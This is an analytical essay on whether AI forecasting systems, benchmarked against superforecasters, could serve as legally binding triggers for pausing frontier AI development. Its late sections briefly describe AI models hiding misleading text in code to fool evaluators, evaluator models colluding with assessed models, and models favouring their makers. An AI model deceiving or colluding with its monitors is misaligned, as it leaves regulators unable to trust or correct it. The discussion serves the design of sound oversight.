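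Anonymous forecasts protect panellists from this pressure. If the organisers publish the members' names but not who forecast what, employers can't punish a member for an unwelcome forecast, and campaigners can't single that member out. But anonymity also hides a member who shades every forecast in the same direction. An auditor with access to the individual forecasts could reveal this pattern by comparing the member's forecasts on dozens of questions, some that carry obligations and similar ones that don't. The audit would probably miss a member who lied only once, by two percentage points, even about an important model.

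## Forecasts by AI systems and a proposal to regulate by them

An AI forecaster has no shares in a developer and no job to lose over an unwelcome answer, and it can answer hundreds of questions in the time a panel needs for one. These advantages mattered little while the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate, but in 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched them in three separate comparisons.

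### How AI systems compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI notes that a model therefore can't have seen the answers in training. The institute generates "dataset" questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

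Superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was among the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

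Two forecasters that are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ slightly in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by as much as the system and the superforecasters did. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it can compare them with newer systems only indirectly.

In his own analysis of the data, Abaluck shows how to compare a newer AI system with superforecasters through older models. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 Brier points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds that both models answered. If superforecasters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.040 in 2024, a newer system that beat GPT-4.1 by 0.025 would match them. Any error in the 0.015 carries over into the comparison with people.

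Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams forecast better than individuals. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies a good price will score well without adding information. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but copying would be a serious weakness in a safeguard trigger, because many AI dangers have no well-traded market to copy.

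In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on topical questions that Metaculus (2026) releases in weekly batches. There are about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten, which gives the example of who will win an election in Nepal. People took the first two places in spring 2026, with an AI system third. AI systems took the top two places in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes this as the first win for an AI. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first. The results still persuaded De Neufville (2026), who in *Tetlock Among the Machines* withdrew his view from a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

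FutureEval, another Metaculus series, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, so where the professionals gave the outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which corresponds to 49.9% against 50%. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

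### Why the results may not carry over

All three tests can score only resolved questions, most of which concern events a few weeks or months away. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, where even a very capable forecaster can barely improve on a simple rule. If the better of two football teams wins 60% of the time, someone who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On questions like this, forecasters of very different ability get similar scores, so parity is easy to reach.

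Rare disasters also leave little data to work from, and there is no data series for epidemics started with AI's help. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does well on data-rich subjects such as weather and sport but struggles with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse.

Alexander reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that they seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

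AI might eventually be better than panels at separating cause from correlation. One way to do this is to forecast an outcome under every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which are far too many for a panel to forecast but only moderately expensive to run through a model. The institute is testing this method in the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes, which they can't do with the release of a dangerous model.

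AI forecasters, like people, have tended to underestimate AI progress. One possible reason is the instructions developers give them. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for elections, but it would lead bots to predict dates for capability thresholds that are too late.

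### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe on a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the forecasts come from the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

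The Forecasting Research Institute runs four AI models every week for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

The main question concerns a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. The institute's LEAP panel of experts answered a similar question in May and June:

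| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts | LEAP experts, slow AI progress | LEAP experts, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' figure is three times the experts' and also exceeds the experts' figure for a world of rapid progress. The higher figure may reflect an assumption of very rapid progress, or a higher estimate of AI's danger at any given rate of progress. The two sets of forecasts were also made three months apart. Events in the next few years are unlikely to show which is closer, since both give a catastrophe before 2030 a very low probability.

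A trigger tied to AIRO's 12-month forecast would show almost no danger until the period of higher risk had nearly arrived. AIRO put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. That leaves 0.46 percentage points for the following three and a third years, or about 0.14% a year, fourteen times the rate for the first year.

The models' forecasts also differ. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The headline figure of 6% is the average of the middle two, so both were between about 4.5% and 7.5%. If one of those two had been 1.5% instead, the headline figure would have dropped to between 3% and 4.5%. Such a drop could happen without any change in the world, because new models replace old ones in the group as the new ones climb the capability index. A regulator could guard against this by running the old and new groups side by side for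 several weeks before switching.

AIRO also links risk to AI progress. In September, the median forecast for the best score on the index six months later was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again, assuming a higher score that it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure to about 0.67%. A developer with a trigger at 0.5% could learn from such a forecast that one unexpectedly strong model might fire it, and start preparing before that model existed. As with other conditional forecasts, though, the higher score need not be the cause of the extra risk.

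The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference when it asked LEAP's experts to compare slow and rapid progress. Their forecast for 2030 rose more than twelvefold, from 0.08% under slow progress to 1% under rapid progress. But those scenarios are far apart. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

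AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms may be more useful for triggers, because they could happen sooner. Readers have to check how the harms are defined, though, because an incident reaches one of the severity levels if it either kills 100,000 people or does $220 billion in damage, so a purely financial cyberattack could qualify. The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people, not a replacement.

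### Panels of simulated experts

AIRO's models forecast individually. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to simulate a Delphi panel. They gave five copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence analyst. Another model acted as the organiser and summarised the answers between rounds.

Nobody can observe the true probability that, for example, a criminal group with a certain AI model will create working malware, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on quantities they could check. For three benchmarks of hacking tasks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym), they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average.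 Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the estimates used the evidence. When they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Most of the accuracy thus came from knowing which agents were being assessed. This is encouraging for filling gaps in a table of known models, but less so for estimating the performance of a new model with no reputation. On CyberGym, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as is usually the case when a developer trains a new frontier model.

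Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human expert studies with simulated panels. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's simulated panel was within 5.0 points of one of them. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts differed from the human estimates, as they had in SaferAI's own simulation. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, the simulated panels estimated the sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

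The ransomware study also showed how useful it is to be able to repeat an elicitation easily, without having to reconvene a human panel. The simulated experts' first estimates of the average ransom were far too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if it does. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most had started from the product, $165,000, although the question was about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and ran the panel again, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

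The five simulated experts provide much less diversity than five people. In the first round of the ransomware study, giving the same model a different expert background changed an estimate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while switching to a different model changed it by 4.8. After discussion, the figures were 0.5 and 4.4. If five simulated experts agreed to within half a point, a developer or regulator could easily mistake this for strong evidence, even though they had in effect consulted one model.

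### Abaluck's proposal

AIRO and the simulated panels have no power over developers. Abaluck proposes giving AI forecasts legal force. He argues that rules based on capabilities models have already shown can come too late, because a dangerous change may occur in an ability nobody is measuring.

A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of frontier models. These systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier AI company. Each would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. If the forecast risk became too high, the company would have to pause frontier development while people carried out a thorough audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

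Every forecast would have to specify the company's action, the harmful event and its severity, the deadline, the area the forecast covers, and the part the model must have played in the event. The evaluators would use the same template to forecast more frequent outcomes, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents, so that the agency could check the evaluators' accuracy.

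Abaluck wants this check to come before the evaluators gain any power. They would have to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of ordinary events, and that they can predict steps towards a catastrophe, such as AI's ability to improve other AI. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with four times for a skilled person. An evaluator could try to predict the next model's result. Superforecasters would supply less frequent forecasts until the evaluators had matched them.

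An evaluator that has read a company's internal calendar will predict the company's next release date better than any outsider, even if it has no skill at forecasting. To compare its forecasting skill with people's, the agency would have to give the same documents to a few people with security clearance.

### Setting the cutoff and ending the pause

Abaluck doesn't say what probability should start a pause. He considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable and leaves lower probabilities to separate analysis. The threshold is hard to set because it depends on what the pause would achieve. Suppose a pause costs $20 billion and halves the chance of an attack that kills a million people, and society values each life saved at $10 million. The attack would cost $10 trillion, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of an attack without a pause exceeds 0.4%. If the pause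 removed only a tenth of the risk, the cutoff would be 2%. The evaluators would forecast the risk of continuing, but not how much a pause would reduce it. Abaluck acknowledges that their forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

The rule for combining risks matters too. He suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the individual risks. If an evaluator puts biological disaster at 0.8%, cyber disaster at 0.7% and loss of control at 0.6%, the largest is 0.8%, but the chance of at least one is about 2.1% if they are independent. A 1% cutoff would start a pause if applied to the combined risk, but not if applied to the largest one. Similarly, five developers could each stay at 0.5% while together creating a risk of about 2.5%.

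Frequent forecasts also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the best estimate of a company's risk stays at 0.8% all year, but random variation gives each weekly forecast a 5% chance of exceeding a 1% cutoff. If the weekly errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pause in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Requiring two high forecasts in a row would reduce that chance to about 11%, but it would also delay any justified pause by a week.

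The rule for resuming gives the company a clear goal, unlike an open-ended ban. The rule works if the audit finds better safeguards or shows that the evaluators were mistaken. If neither happens, the forecast may stay high and the pause could last indefinitely. The company could also have to stop and restart work repeatedly if the forecast hovers around the cutoff. The agency could reduce this problem by setting a lower level for resuming than for pausing, such as 0.5% to resume and 1% to pause.

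### Secrets, concealment and collusion

An evaluator that had read all of a company's code would be an obvious target for spies. Abaluck proposes running evaluators in secure environments that release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Evaluators would be safer than human panellists in one respect, because the agency could delete an evaluator's working memory after each forecast, while a person may take what she has learned to her next employer.

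But today's best AI forecasters depend on live web searches, and a search query can reveal what the forecaster has been reading. With no outbound connection, evaluators would have to work from copies of the news that the agency brought in. The agency would also need copies of the models. To let it run Claude as an evaluator at OpenAI, for example, Anthropic would have to trust it to keep Claude's weights safe. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid that problem. In the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

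A company that feared a pause might hide evidence. Abaluck proposes audits of the records, large fines, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. Auditors could compare a company's computing bills with its recorded training runs, which would expose a large secret run. They could not easily detect employees discussing alarming results in person, as some will once they know that software reads and assesses their research notes.

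AI models inside the company might also conceal things. A model that helps write the code could leave text in it that misleads an evaluator. Abaluck concedes that nobody can prevent this entirely. He would have evaluators allow for the risk in their forecasts and put models that deliberately hide code under stricter controls.

The evaluators might also collude with the models they assess, perhaps in return for a promised benefit. To guard against this, he proposes using models of different origins, keeping companies from learning which ones, and raising an alarm at any sign of communication between them. But few developers make frontier models, so even without collusion, a company could guess the likely evaluators, test its documents on them in advance, and rewrite the documents until the forecasts came out low.

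### Models that assess their makers' products

AIRO's four launch models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products are among the main subjects of the forecasts. This is a conflict of interest because each company chooses its models' training data and decides which answers to reward. A company that trains its models to describe its safety work favourably may unintentionally lower their forecasts of the risks it poses.

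The published figures do not show such a bias. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for 2050, but the forecast from Fable 5.1, also an Anthropic model, must have been at least three times as high. AIRO's questions are also about AI in general. Any bias could have a larger effect on a forecast about one company's next model, and that forecast would matter more if it could stop the company's work. The conflict of interest is greatest when a model assesses its own successor, because its maker would gain directly from a low forecast.

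A regulator could bar models from assessing their own maker's products. With AIRO's four launch models, the estimate of OpenAI's risk would then come entirely from two models made by Anthropic, a competitor that might gain from a pause at OpenAI. It would be better to test for favouritism by giving each model the same documents twice, with the company names swapped, and comparing its forecasts. A consistent difference would reveal favouritism, but only if the model couldn't recognise the company from its code.

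### Speed, cost and shared errors

Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. An AI ensemble can produce new forecasts on dozens of outcomes every week, so its forecasts can take a new model into account before a human panel has finished its survey. By his estimate, general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so a regulator would not have to depend on a single start-up.

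Averaging many forecasts adds little accuracy if they share the same errors. Suppose *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a pairwise correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster. If the errors of AI models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four models reduces the variance by only 15%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by less than 20%. Averaging the forecasts of 20 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by about two-thirds. These correlations are invented, but models that learn from much of the same text and find the same articles when they search are likely to share errors.

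Adding more systems can make a forecast worse. In FutureEval, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. A regulator would do better to use a few accurate systems of different origins than to use many systems.

### Whether to keep human panels

Human panels are useful mainly because their mistakes may differ from those of AI systems. The disagreement between AIRO and LEAP about the risk by 2050 gave a reason to examine the models' assumptions about AI progress. People may also overreact less to news. According to Good Judgment, markets swung towards expecting US interest rates to stop rising when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An evaluator that relied on market prices would have changed its forecast too. But human forecasts go out of date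 as a standard of comparison. The dispute over ForecastBench exists largely because the institute's last superforecasts were from 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

The opposing argument is that people now add delay and expense but little accuracy. The professionals' lead in FutureEval was 0.26 points, and both people and AI systems have underestimated the pace of AI progress, the subject where a second opinion would be most valuable. People also increasingly use AI to make their forecasts. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, though always with people involved. If panellists ask the same models that the regulator runs, their answers will wrongly appear to be independent confirmation.

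How much a human panel adds depends on that independence. If a human panel and an AI panel are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts removes 35% of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.9, it removes only 5%, which would hardly justify waiting three weeks for a survey. A regulator could measure the correlation on questions that resolve quickly, provided some panellists agreed to work without AI. It could not do this for disasters, so if the two panels' disaster forecasts differed widely, an audit would be more useful than averaging them.
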